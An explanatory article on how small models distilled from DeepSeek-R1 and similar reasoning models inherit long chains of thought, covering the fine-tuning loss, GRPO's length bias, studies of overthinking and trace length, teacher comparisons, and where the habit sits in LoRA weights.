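# How Smaller Models Inherit Long Chains of Thought from the Reasoning Models They Are Distilled From

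## What a reasoning trace is and how a smaller model is trained on it

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it gives its answer. Reasoning models do much better than ordinary language models on mathematics, programming and science questions, but they cost more to run because they may write thousands of words where an ordinary model writes a paragraph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and six smaller models trained to imitate the same kind of text. Training on a large model's chains of thought has since become a common way to build a small reasoning model. The small model becomes considerably more skilled, and it also picks up the large model's long chains of thought, repeated checking and tendency to overthink easy questions.

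A riddle shows what such text looks like: "What has cities but no houses, forests without trees and rivers without water?" An ordinary instruction-tuned model (one trained to respond directly to requests) can answer in one line that it is a map. R1's answer takes about 230 words. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) prints it with a label on each piece. R1 restates the task, then reasons from the first clue that the thing must represent a city rather than be one. It considers a city without residential buildings and rejects the idea. In a sentence beginning with "Wait", it returns to the thought that something might display cities. This nearly solves the riddle, but R1 continues through the other clues. It considers land that has lost its trees, then a dry riverbed, rejects both, and names the map only in its last sentence.

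A *trace* is the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes for one problem, with or without the final answer. Researchers measure its length in *tokens*, the units that language models read and write, each about three quarters of an English word. R1's trace for the riddle was roughly 300 tokens, which is short. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* and tested it on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking per problem and solved 61.8% of the problems. GPT-4o, an ordinary model from OpenAI, wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

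Using more tokens does not by itself improve results. When the researchers had GPT-4o answer each problem sixteen times and took the majority answer, it used more tokens in total than R1, but its solve rate barely changed. Their explanation is that separate short answers cannot build on one another, whereas within a single long trace the model can go back after an error and try something else.

### The training objective

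*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the *teacher*. With reasoning models the usual form is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The developer takes a language model that already exists, feeds it a question followed by the teacher's trace and answer, and adjusts it so that it predicts each next token of that text better. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

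$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $T$ is the number of tokens in the teacher's text, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The student's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are written $\theta$. The term $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's text so far. The logarithm turns this probability into a penalty. A token that the student predicts with certainty adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

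The training loss does not measure whether a token was useful. In one training sample that Guo and colleagues print, the problem asks for the whole number $n$ at which a certain minimum is also a whole number. Partway through the trace, R1's predecessor arrives at the right formula, $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. The next line begins "Wait, that seems too simplified", and the model lists its steps again, finds them correct, and continues to the answer, 12. A clean write-up of the solution follows the trace. The recheck changed nothing in this case, though in another trace it might have caught a mistake. The loss treats the recheck's tokens exactly like those of the derivation. The marker that closes the chain of thought is also just another token for the student to predict.

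*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. R1's long traces developed during RL, where the reward for reasoning problems depended mainly on a correct final answer. In SFT, the student only continues the teacher's text during training, so it doesn't have to continue its own text, mistakes included, until it is in use. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token.

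### DeepSeek's recipe

The traces used to train the models described as distilled from R1 came from an earlier version of R1, not the finished model. DeepSeek's engineers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran a first stage of RL. They used the resulting model to generate several responses to each problem in a large set.

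They kept only the correct traces. They checked many answers with a fixed rule; for other problems, they used DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, to compare the response with a reference answer. They also removed traces that were hard to read because they mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained. None of these filters removed correct traces for being longer than necessary, so a trace with an early solution followed by four checks would have passed.

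About 200,000 more samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's training data. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought before the answer. The engineers included no chain of thought for trivial messages such as "hello", so the student models were also trained on some examples of immediate answers.

The complete set has 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. The 395,285 mathematics samples average 6,094 tokens and the 211,129 code samples average 7,436, compared with 1,420 for the general samples. That comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, 92% of them from mathematics and code. General samples make up more than a fifth of the set but only about 6% of its tokens. The loss has one term per token, so long traces make up most of what the student is trained on. Guo and colleagues estimate that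 producing the set took 5,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000 of the $294,000 total for R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero.

The students began as six openly available models, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. DeepSeek trained each one for two to three passes over the data, on samples of up to 32,768 tokens. It ran no RL stage on the students because the researchers wanted to show what distillation could do alone, though they expected RL to raise the scores substantially. DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 samples to train R1 itself, fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on them and then giving that model a second round of RL.

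### Benchmarks and scores

Four benchmarks come up again and again in research on trace length:

- GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems and is the easiest of the four.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems on five levels of difficulty.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students with fifteen problems to a paper.
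- GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; most studies use its "Diamond" subset.

Two settings affect any score on them. *Temperature* controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At zero the model always takes the most probable one, which researchers call greedy decoding. DeepSeek used 0.6, because greedy decoding made models with long outputs repeat themselves more and made results less stable. It then averaged over many responses per question, 64 for AIME and GPQA and 16 for MATH-500. The other setting is the token limit, here 32,768. The cutting off of a response at that limit is *truncation*, and a truncated response often scores nothing because the model has not yet given an answer. (The same word also covers deliberately cutting a trace before training on it.)

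The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. The number in a student's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
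| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | – | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |

These results are from early 2025, and the two ordinary models at the bottom date from 2024. It was striking at the time that a student with 1.5 billion parameters beat both of them at competition mathematics. The same student fell far behind both on GPQA, which depends more on scientific knowledge. The traces evidently gave it a way to work through mathematics problems more than they improved it in general.

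The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME, close to the 74.0% scored by its actual teacher, the intermediate model that wrote the traces. Guo and colleagues also trained the same starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME. For a model of that size, imitating a stronger model's traces worked much better than discovering its own, at least with that amount of RL.

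Researchers have since moved on to newer models. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) uses Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, and the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker-3. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student rather than a larger model. It supplies answers reached after full traces, and the student learns to give the same answers after partial ones. "Teacher" and "student" are roles in a training run, so the teacher need not be larger than the student.

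### Useful length and habit

The students write like their teacher on many kinds of questions. Venhoff and colleagues gave 100 tasks, from logic puzzles to open-ended problems, to five of the models distilled from R1 and to five ordinary models of matching size. The students averaged 27.6 sentences per response and the ordinary models 14.4. The students spent a larger share of their sentences on backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples, and a smaller share on recalling facts. GPT-4o labelled the sentences and made some errors, so these shares are approximate. The experiments capped responses at 1,000 tokens, which probably reduced the measured gap in length.

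Some of this length must help the students, or they would not have gained so much on AIME, but some of it looks wasted. Guo and colleagues themselves list overthinking among R1's faults, meaning that the model keeps reasoning on simpler questions after this has stopped improving the answer. Silvestri and Cetin write that distilled students partly inherit such inefficiencies. The question is which part of the inherited length helps the student.

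How much of a long trace a model needs depends at least on the difficulty of the problem. Silvestri and Cetin stopped models after a fixed number of thinking tokens and made them answer at once. Before they trained it further, Qwen3-4B scored 94.5% on GSM8K with up to 8,192 thinking tokens and 91.6% with up to 1,024. On MATH-500, the same reduction lowered its score from 91.4% to 67.0%. Thinking past the first thousand or so tokens therefore made little difference on school arithmetic but a large difference on competition problems. The test is crude, though, because it removes whatever comes last, useful or not, and a student trained on shorter traces from the start might have arranged its work differently.

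## Why the teacher's traces are long and how much of the length is needed

R1's long traces came from RL, and the process is easiest to follow in its forerunner, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL alone, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model wrote 16 responses to each question. A mathematics response earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and a separate reward covered the format. Neither reward depended on the quality or length of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became steadily longer.

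### A reward for the final answer only

Suppose a model's first attempt at a problem is right 60% of the time, and a recheck corrects one wrong answer in ten but spoils one right answer in a hundred. The recheck raises the average reward from 0.60 to 0.634. It may double the length of the response, but that doesn't lower the reward unless the developer adds a length penalty, so training makes rechecks more likely. On a question the model always gets right, a recheck that changes nothing leaves the reward at 1, so training doesn't discourage it.

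A response that hits the token limit is cut off and usually gets no accuracy reward. DeepSeek set this limit at 32,768 tokens for R1-Zero and doubled it after 8,200 training steps. R1-Zero's responses became much longer at that point and its accuracy jumped, so at least some of the extra length was useful.

Some of the checking was present before RL. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. It already wrote "wait" and "Aha" and went back to verify its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but they found that this self-reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

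Some of the checking in R1 was also a design choice. DeepSeek's researchers preferred reasoning that included reflection and verification in the examples they used for fine-tuning before R1's first RL stage, though they asked for very short reasoning on sums such as 1 + 1. The model that later wrote the students' training traces had therefore been trained on examples of checking before RL began to reward it.

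### The length bias in GRPO

Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in the GRPO formula that lengthens wrong answers in particular. GRPO scores each response against the others in its group. If response $i$ has reward $R_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover all the responses to the same question. A positive advantage makes the response's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Apart from a limit on how far a single update can move the model, training maximizes the average, over all the responses in the group, of

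$$\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} r_{i,t}$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $r_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives token $t$ divided by the probability it gave that token when it generated the response. The bias comes from dividing by $L_i$, which spreads one fixed penalty or bonus over all the tokens of a response.

In a group of four responses, two right and two wrong, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each wrong response has an advantage of −1. If one wrong response has 100 tokens, each token gets a penalty of 1/100, or 0.01. If the other has 1,000 tokens, each gets only 0.001. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer wrong response a tenth as strongly, and over many updates the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, dividing by length favors short ones, because each token gets a larger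 bonus.

The overall effect on length therefore depends on how often the model fails. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a study of models that also read images, argues that a hard training set produces more wrong attempts, which push the model towards longer outputs until it solves most of the questions. This fits an experiment in *RL in Name Only?* (2025), where a simpler fine-tuning method led to longer outputs when the training data included wrong answers as well as right ones.

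Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right") removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Each token of a wrong answer then gets the same penalty regardless of the answer's length, so the total penalty for the 1,000-token failure is ten times that for the 100-token one. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO, responses kept growing even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter without hurting accuracy. Length still rose along with the reward, however, so the bias explains only part of the growth.

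Later recipes make the correction in different ways. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, gives equal weight to every token across all the responses. *λ-GRPO* (2025) argues that both fixes only partly remove the length bias and proposes learning the weights instead. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO to developers whose models write increasingly long responses without becoming more accurate.

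It is uncertain how much this bias lengthened R1's own traces, because the GRPO objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length. PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, usually applies a small penalty at each token for drifting away from a reference model. These penalties add up over a long response, which may hold its length down. GRPO instead puts the drift term directly into the loss, and *DeepSeek-R1* names this as a difference that may have left responses more room to grow.

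### Text after the first correct answer

One way to estimate how much of a trace is unnecessary is to find where the correct answer first appears. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this for R1 and for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, using another language model to split each response into "solutions", stretches of text that each state an answer. When asked to add 2 and 3, QwQ wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution was correct and was 39 tokens long.

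On MATH-500, both models wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels and 3.0 on the two hardest, and R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Total length still rose with difficulty because each solution to a hard problem was longer. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. Only about half of R1's tokens on MATH-500 were used to reach the first correct answer. The second solution often repeated the first one's method as a check, and the third more often tried a new method.

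These results are for the first generation of open reasoning models, but the pattern has lasted. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) divided the number of the step where the correct answer first appears by the total number of steps. A ratio of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it had the answer. They tested three models on MATH-500: the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student; DeepScaleR, which is that student with further RL; and Qwen3-8B. In all three, more than half of the correct responses continued past the answer. In one example, the student reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. Neither the additional RL nor the stronger model improved the ratio much. The count is strict, though, because a single extra line brings a response below 1.

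Both measurements also rely on knowing which answer is correct, which the model doesn't know when it decides whether to stop. In the remaining few percent of Chen and colleagues' cases, a later solution corrected the first, so a rule that always stopped at the first answer would have gotten them wrong. The correct answer also comes later on harder tasks. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tracked the intermediate solutions that reasoning models proposed for puzzles of increasing size. On the simplest puzzles, the models often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately complex puzzles, they tried wrong solutions first and mostly reached the right one late in the trace.

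### The best length for a problem

Correct traces are shorter than wrong ones on average, but that alone doesn't show that length does harm. Harder problems tend to produce both longer traces and more wrong answers, so the averages would differ even if length made no difference on any individual problem. To control for difficulty, researchers have to compare several attempts at the same problem.

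In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) had R1 write 50 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. They sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length and measured each group's accuracy. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. The same pattern appeared across the whole benchmark when they put each problem's trace lengths on a common scale. In multiplication, the peak appeared only with numbers of seven to eleven digits. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and nearly always failed with numbers of more than twelve, whatever the length of the trace.

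*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports a similar result, also with lengths adjusted within each question. Accuracy barely changed with length on easy questions or the hardest ones. On questions the model solved some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct response.

Marjanović and colleagues later repeated the AIME test on Qwen3-235B and on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and accuracy again peaked at a medium length in both. Qwen3 writes even longer traces than R1 and rechecks its work in the same way, whereas gpt-oss writes much shorter traces without R1's repeated verification. The peak is therefore relative to each model's own range of lengths, and no single number of tokens suits every model.

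Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, controlled for difficulty more simply. They sampled 20 responses to each question, excluded any with unfinished thinking, and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over three sets of competition mathematics problems, with the average number of thinking tokens in brackets. R1-0528 is a later version of R1.

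| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 (5,791) | 55.5 (11,218) | 37.8 (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 (10,109) | 68.9 (14,685) | 56.7 (21,867) |
| R1-0528 | 83.3 (12,750) | 78.2 (18,954) | 58.9 (24,615) |

Smaller students show the same relationship. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared right and wrong responses only on problems where a model had produced both. The wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens in R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student and 5,910 tokens in the 7-billion-parameter one.

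The results of these studies differ somewhat for very short traces. Hassid and colleagues found that the shortest of 20 attempts was at least as good as a random one in most comparisons, while the other two studies found that accuracy drops when a trace is much shorter than usual for its problem. In all three, the longest attempts did worst.

Even comparing traces for the same question doesn't show that length causes errors, since a trace may be long because the model is already failing. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two explanations. In one, R1 starts down a wrong path and keeps trying until it gives up, so the length results from the failure. In the other, R1 finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it during a recheck and ends with a different one. Stopping earlier would have preserved the right answer only in the second case.

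Hard problems may still need long thinking. Hassid and colleagues split the mathematics problems into thirds by each model's success rate. R1-0528 used about 13,000 thinking tokens on the easiest third and 28,400 on the hardest. On the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, its right and wrong answers had the same average length, 17,900 tokens, and the other three models' right answers were slightly longer than their wrong ones. Marjanović and colleagues also caution that, despite the peak they found, longer thinking may still help with harder problems.

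### Stopping traces early

Stopping a model early, as Silvestri and Cetin did, tests more directly how much length it needs. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) stopped R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1-32B, another model of the same size, at limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems. The R1 student's accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 37.8% with 2,000 and peaked at 12,000, so additional thinking helped over most of that range. School arithmetic again needed far less. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 used an average of 1,388 tokens on GSM8K without a limit, and that they could remove nearly half of its output with little loss of accuracy.

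Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, chose the stopping point separately for each response. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through a trace. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that depends mostly on recall, the probes could often predict the final answers of R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b long before they appeared in the text. Stopping once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux but only 30% on GPQA Diamond, while keeping accuracy similar. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's predicted answer shifted substantially, which suggests they often reflect real uncertainty.

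The researchers also probed R1's students on MMLU-Redux. The smaller the model, the less accurately a probe could predict its answer at the start of the trace. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. Reasoning that is redundant for the teacher may therefore be necessary for a small student.

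## How training on traces passes their length to the student

In SFT, a student learns from the same traces how to work through a problem and how long to keep working on it. Every token counts equally in the loss, including those in rechecks, so a student that fits the traces well learns to write at similar length, whether or not the teacher needed all of it.

### What the loss teaches about stopping

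A model's chain of thought ends when the model generates the closing marker instead of another token such as "Wait". The training loss is lowest when the student gives each possible next token the same probability as the teacher does at that point. Suppose that each time the teacher reaches or confirms an answer, it closes the chain of thought with probability 0.2 and otherwise starts another check. A student that fits these traces perfectly will do the same, so it will write an average of 0.8/0.2 = 4 checks after its first answer. If the teacher stopped half the time, the average would be one check.

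The traces don't label which checks were needless. A check that catches a mistake can start with the same words as one that changes nothing, and the student has to predict those words before the outcome appears. Keeping only traces with correct answers doesn't help, since they contain both kinds of check. Comparing a correct trace with a much shorter correct trace for the same problem would help, but supervised fine-tuning has no way to mark one correct trace as better than another.

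The student can partly learn when to check from the problem and the text so far. But the teacher's "Wait" may also reflect uncertainty that shows only in its internal activations, as Boppana and colleagues' probes suggest, and the student never sees those activations. Where the text gives no clue, the student minimizes its loss by checking at the teacher's average rate.

Some tokens change the student more than others, even though the loss weights them all equally. If the student gives the teacher's next token probability $p$, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, so a token with probability 0.99 changes the student very little. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured the loss on each token when they trained Qwen3-8B on R1's traces. Before training, about 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1,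 meaning the student already gave them a probability above 0.9. After training, about 75% did.

The tokens with the highest loss were mostly words that turn the reasoning in a new direction, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Now". Training reduced the average loss on a representative group of these words from 3.54 to 1.53, which means the student typically gave the teacher's word a probability of about 3% before training and 22% afterwards. So much of what the student learns from R1's traces is where to change direction, and it could already predict many of the calculations in between easily.

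### The same students with two different teachers

If length passes through the text in this way, the same student should write long or short responses depending on which model's traces it learns from. Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues tested this with R1 and gpt-oss-120b in *Learning to Reason* (2025). They took 300,000 mathematics problems with R1's responses from a public NVIDIA dataset and had gpt-oss-120b answer the same problems. They kept the 242,000 that both models answered correctly. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss-120b's about 3,500, a ratio of 4.4.

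The researchers then trained two base models with 12 billion parameters, Mistral-Nemo and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, once on each set of traces. The table shows the percentage of problems each student solved in at least one of eight attempts and its average response length in tokens.

| Student | Benchmark | Solved, gpt-oss traces | Solved, R1 traces | Tokens, gpt-oss traces | Tokens, R1 traces |
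|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | GSM8K | 96.4 | 97.2 | 609 | 3,883 |
| Mistral-Nemo | MATH-500 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 3,456 | 14,293 |
| Mistral-Nemo | AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12,951 | 29,328 |
| Nemotron-Nano | GSM8K | 97.0 | 97.7 | 375 | 2,010 |
| Nemotron-Nano | MATH-500 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 1,350 | 5,931 |
| Nemotron-Nano | AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 7,980 | 20,179 |

The scores were similar, but students trained on R1's traces wrote about four times as many tokens, close to the ratio in the training data. The ratio was highest on GSM8K, at five to six, although these problems need the least thinking. On AIME it was only about 2.4. The 32,768-token limit probably lowered the ratio there, since the Mistral student trained on R1's traces averaged more than 29,000 tokens.

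NVIDIA had already trained one of the two students, Nemotron-Nano, on R1 traces during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Its loss on R1's traces started low and hardly changed, so it learned little new from them in the experiment. Mistral-Nemo was released before reasoning models and had no such exposure, yet its lengths show much the same ratio, so the effect on length doesn't depend on earlier exposure. Nemotron-Nano's results also show that a model that has learned to produce long traces like R1's can lose much of that tendency through training on shorter ones.

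The experiment is weaker evidence about accuracy. A student that solves a problem once in eight attempts scores the same as one that solves it every time, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so scores of 30.0% and 23.3% differ by just two problems, nine compared with seven. The students also saw the two sets of traces a different number of times, because every run used about 11.5 billion tokens. That is roughly three passes over R1's traces but more than thirteen over the shorter ones from gpt-oss.

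### Branching and deduction

Li, Xi and colleagues made a similar comparison with about 500,000 problems and four students, and found a clear difference in accuracy. They used only correct traces of less than 32,000 tokens from two teachers, R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. They averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with 10 or 32 attempts at each problem on the four harder benchmarks. Three of the students scored about five points lower after training on R1's traces than on those from gpt-oss. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 29.5% with R1's traces and 50.5% with those from gpt-oss.

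The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. On MATH-500, where most scores were near the maximum, the choice of teacher changed the scores of three of the four students by less than one point. It mattered more on harder competitions, which Shmidman and colleagues tested only with AIME and the more lenient eight-attempt score.

Truncation explains only part of the gap. When Li, Xi and colleagues raised the limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens, the average score of the R1-trained Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.5% to 54.9%, but students trained on R1's traces still did worse than those trained on gpt-oss traces. Longer training did not close the gap either. The students trained on R1's traces did worse despite a lower training loss, which settled at 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss traces. The researchers attribute the lower loss to the larger share of routine, easily predicted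 tokens in R1's traces.

To find out how the traces differed, the researchers took 100 from each teacher, for the same problems, and split them into steps of roughly a sentence or a line. DeepSeek-V3.2, another language model, labeled each step *propose*, *deduce*, *verify*, or *backtrack*. A *propose* step introduces a new idea or an alternative path, and a *deduce* step draws the next consequence from what is already established. The model's labels matched those of human experts on 92.5% of a sample of 200 steps.

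| | R1-0528 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per trace | 260 | 113 |
| Propose | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Deduce | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Verify or backtrack | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Chance that another proposal follows a proposal | 53% | 34% |

R1 made about 87 proposals per trace and gpt-oss about 25. More than half of R1's proposals were followed immediately by another proposal, so R1 often left an idea before working out any of its consequences. Explicit checking made up less than 5% of the steps in both models' traces. By this count, R1's extra length comes much more from new ideas and the deductions that follow them than from verification. But the labels depend on how the researchers divided the text, and a recheck that recalculates a result could count mostly as deduction.

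The students picked up this pattern. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another after training on R1's traces than after training on gpt-oss's. In one response, the student had to find where a parabola meets a copy of itself rotated by 60 degrees. It suggested solving the problem numerically, then that the point might map to itself, then that the point might lie at 60 degrees from the axis. It followed none of these suggestions through before making the next. A little later it guessed again, this time from the form the answer had to take.

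Two further experiments tested whether the branches were redundant. In the first, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every training trace and retrained the students. Students of gpt-oss lost more accuracy than students of R1, and some of the R1 students' scores rose. The same difference appeared for Qwen3-8B when they deleted 20% or 30% of the steps. R1's traces contain many abandoned ideas, so losing some of them does little harm, whereas the later steps in gpt-oss's deductions depend on the earlier ones.

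In the second experiment, they removed the traces that branched most. They identified them in two ways:

- by how many more steps R1 had used than gpt-oss on the same problem, as a share of R1's steps;
- by the share of steps that contained words such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively".

Both filters raised average accuracy. With the word filter, Qwen3-8B improved from 57.4% to 59.6% when it trained on only the half of the traces with the least branching, and fell to 56.2% when it trained on the other half. The largest average gain was 3.6 points, for Qwen2.5-7B with the higher token limit, when only the tenth of traces with the most branching was removed.

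Removing the longest fifth of the traces instead lowered the average by 2.9 points for Qwen3-8B and by 5.1 to 6.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The longest traces presumably include many for the hardest problems, which need the length. Excessive branching is therefore a separate problem from length, and a developer who filters by length alone may remove the wrong traces. The branching filter also left much of the difference between teachers. Qwen3-8B gained 2.2 points from it, while the same student did 5.3 points better with traces from gpt-oss.

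### The habit in the student's weights

Comparing R1 with gpt-oss cannot separate the length of a trace from its style, because the two models differ in both. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, tried to vary the teacher more gradually and then looked at what changed inside the student. They used *weight-mixed teachers*. A weight-mixed teacher is a model whose parameters are a weighted average of the parameters of a reasoning model and of a short-answer model from the same family:

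$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

Here $\theta_R$ and $\theta_I$ are the parameters of the reasoning model and the short-answer model. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 takes the teacher from the reasoning model to the short-answer model. The researchers made three series of teachers this way. One mixed R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, another mixed two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and the third mixed R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student with the ordinary Llama model of that size.

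Length fell unevenly as $\lambda$ rose. In the first series, the training solutions averaged 1,348 words at $\lambda = 0$, 679 at 0.2 and 289 at 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the share of the teacher's responses with the marker that closes a chain of thought dropped from 91% to zero. The other two series had similar drops at higher values of $\lambda$.

Kim and colleagues trained three small student models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, only on problems that every mixture in a series had solved, including the short-answer model. None of the long solutions was strictly necessary, but the students still copied them. The students used fewer reflective phrases, such as "wait" and "let me check", as their teacher used fewer.

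The researchers trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the student's weights and learns a small update to add to them. Other work suggests that such an update can hold a reasoning style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, used LoRA to train a 32-billion-parameter model on long traces. LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning while training less than 5% of the parameters.

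In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the update to each weight matrix had 16 directions, which are patterns in the layer's output that the update can strengthen or weaken. While the teachers still wrote out their thinking, the updates they produced in a student shared five to eight of these directions. After the teachers stopped doing so, their updates mostly lacked the shared directions.

To test what the shared directions do, the researchers removed them from a student that had learned from the pure reasoning model. If $\Delta W$ is the update to a weight matrix and the columns of $V$ are the shared directions, the edited update is

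$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^\top)\,\Delta W$$

The product $VV^\top \Delta W$ is the part of the update that lies along the shared directions. Subtracting it leaves the rest unchanged.

On average across all students and teachers, this edit cut responses on MATH-500 problems from 4,820 tokens to 1,075 and reflective phrases from 22.0 per thousand words to 0.6. Accuracy rose from 13.9% to 24.7%. When the researchers instead cut off the unedited student's reasoning at the same length and made it answer, accuracy reached only 16.0%. Before the edit, one student tried to count the positive divisors of 196 by dividing it by one number after another until it hit the limit of 7,680 tokens. After the edit, it used the standard formula and answered correctly in 458 tokens.

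The same students scored 26.9% before any distillation, so training on the long traces had lowered their accuracy, and the edit restored most of the loss. For the two series with larger teachers, the edited students came within 1.3 points of their original accuracy. In those series, the shared directions may hold most of what the student learned from its teacher, whether or not it concerned thinking.

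Other edits also weaken the claim that the habit has one location. In several cases, removing the strongest components of the update worked nearly as well as removing the shared directions. Removing the shared directions worked clearly better only in the first series and for one other student. Even removing an equal amount of random directions from within the update left only 4% to 29% of the reflective phrases, depending on the series.

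The researchers also tried the reverse, adding the shared part of a long-thinking student's update to a student of the short-answer model. At double strength, this made the short-answer student hesitate and reflect early in its responses, but it seldom finished them. In two of the three series, it finished only about 0.1% of its responses, down from more than 80% before the change. The shared part seems to start long thinking without giving the student the ability to end it.

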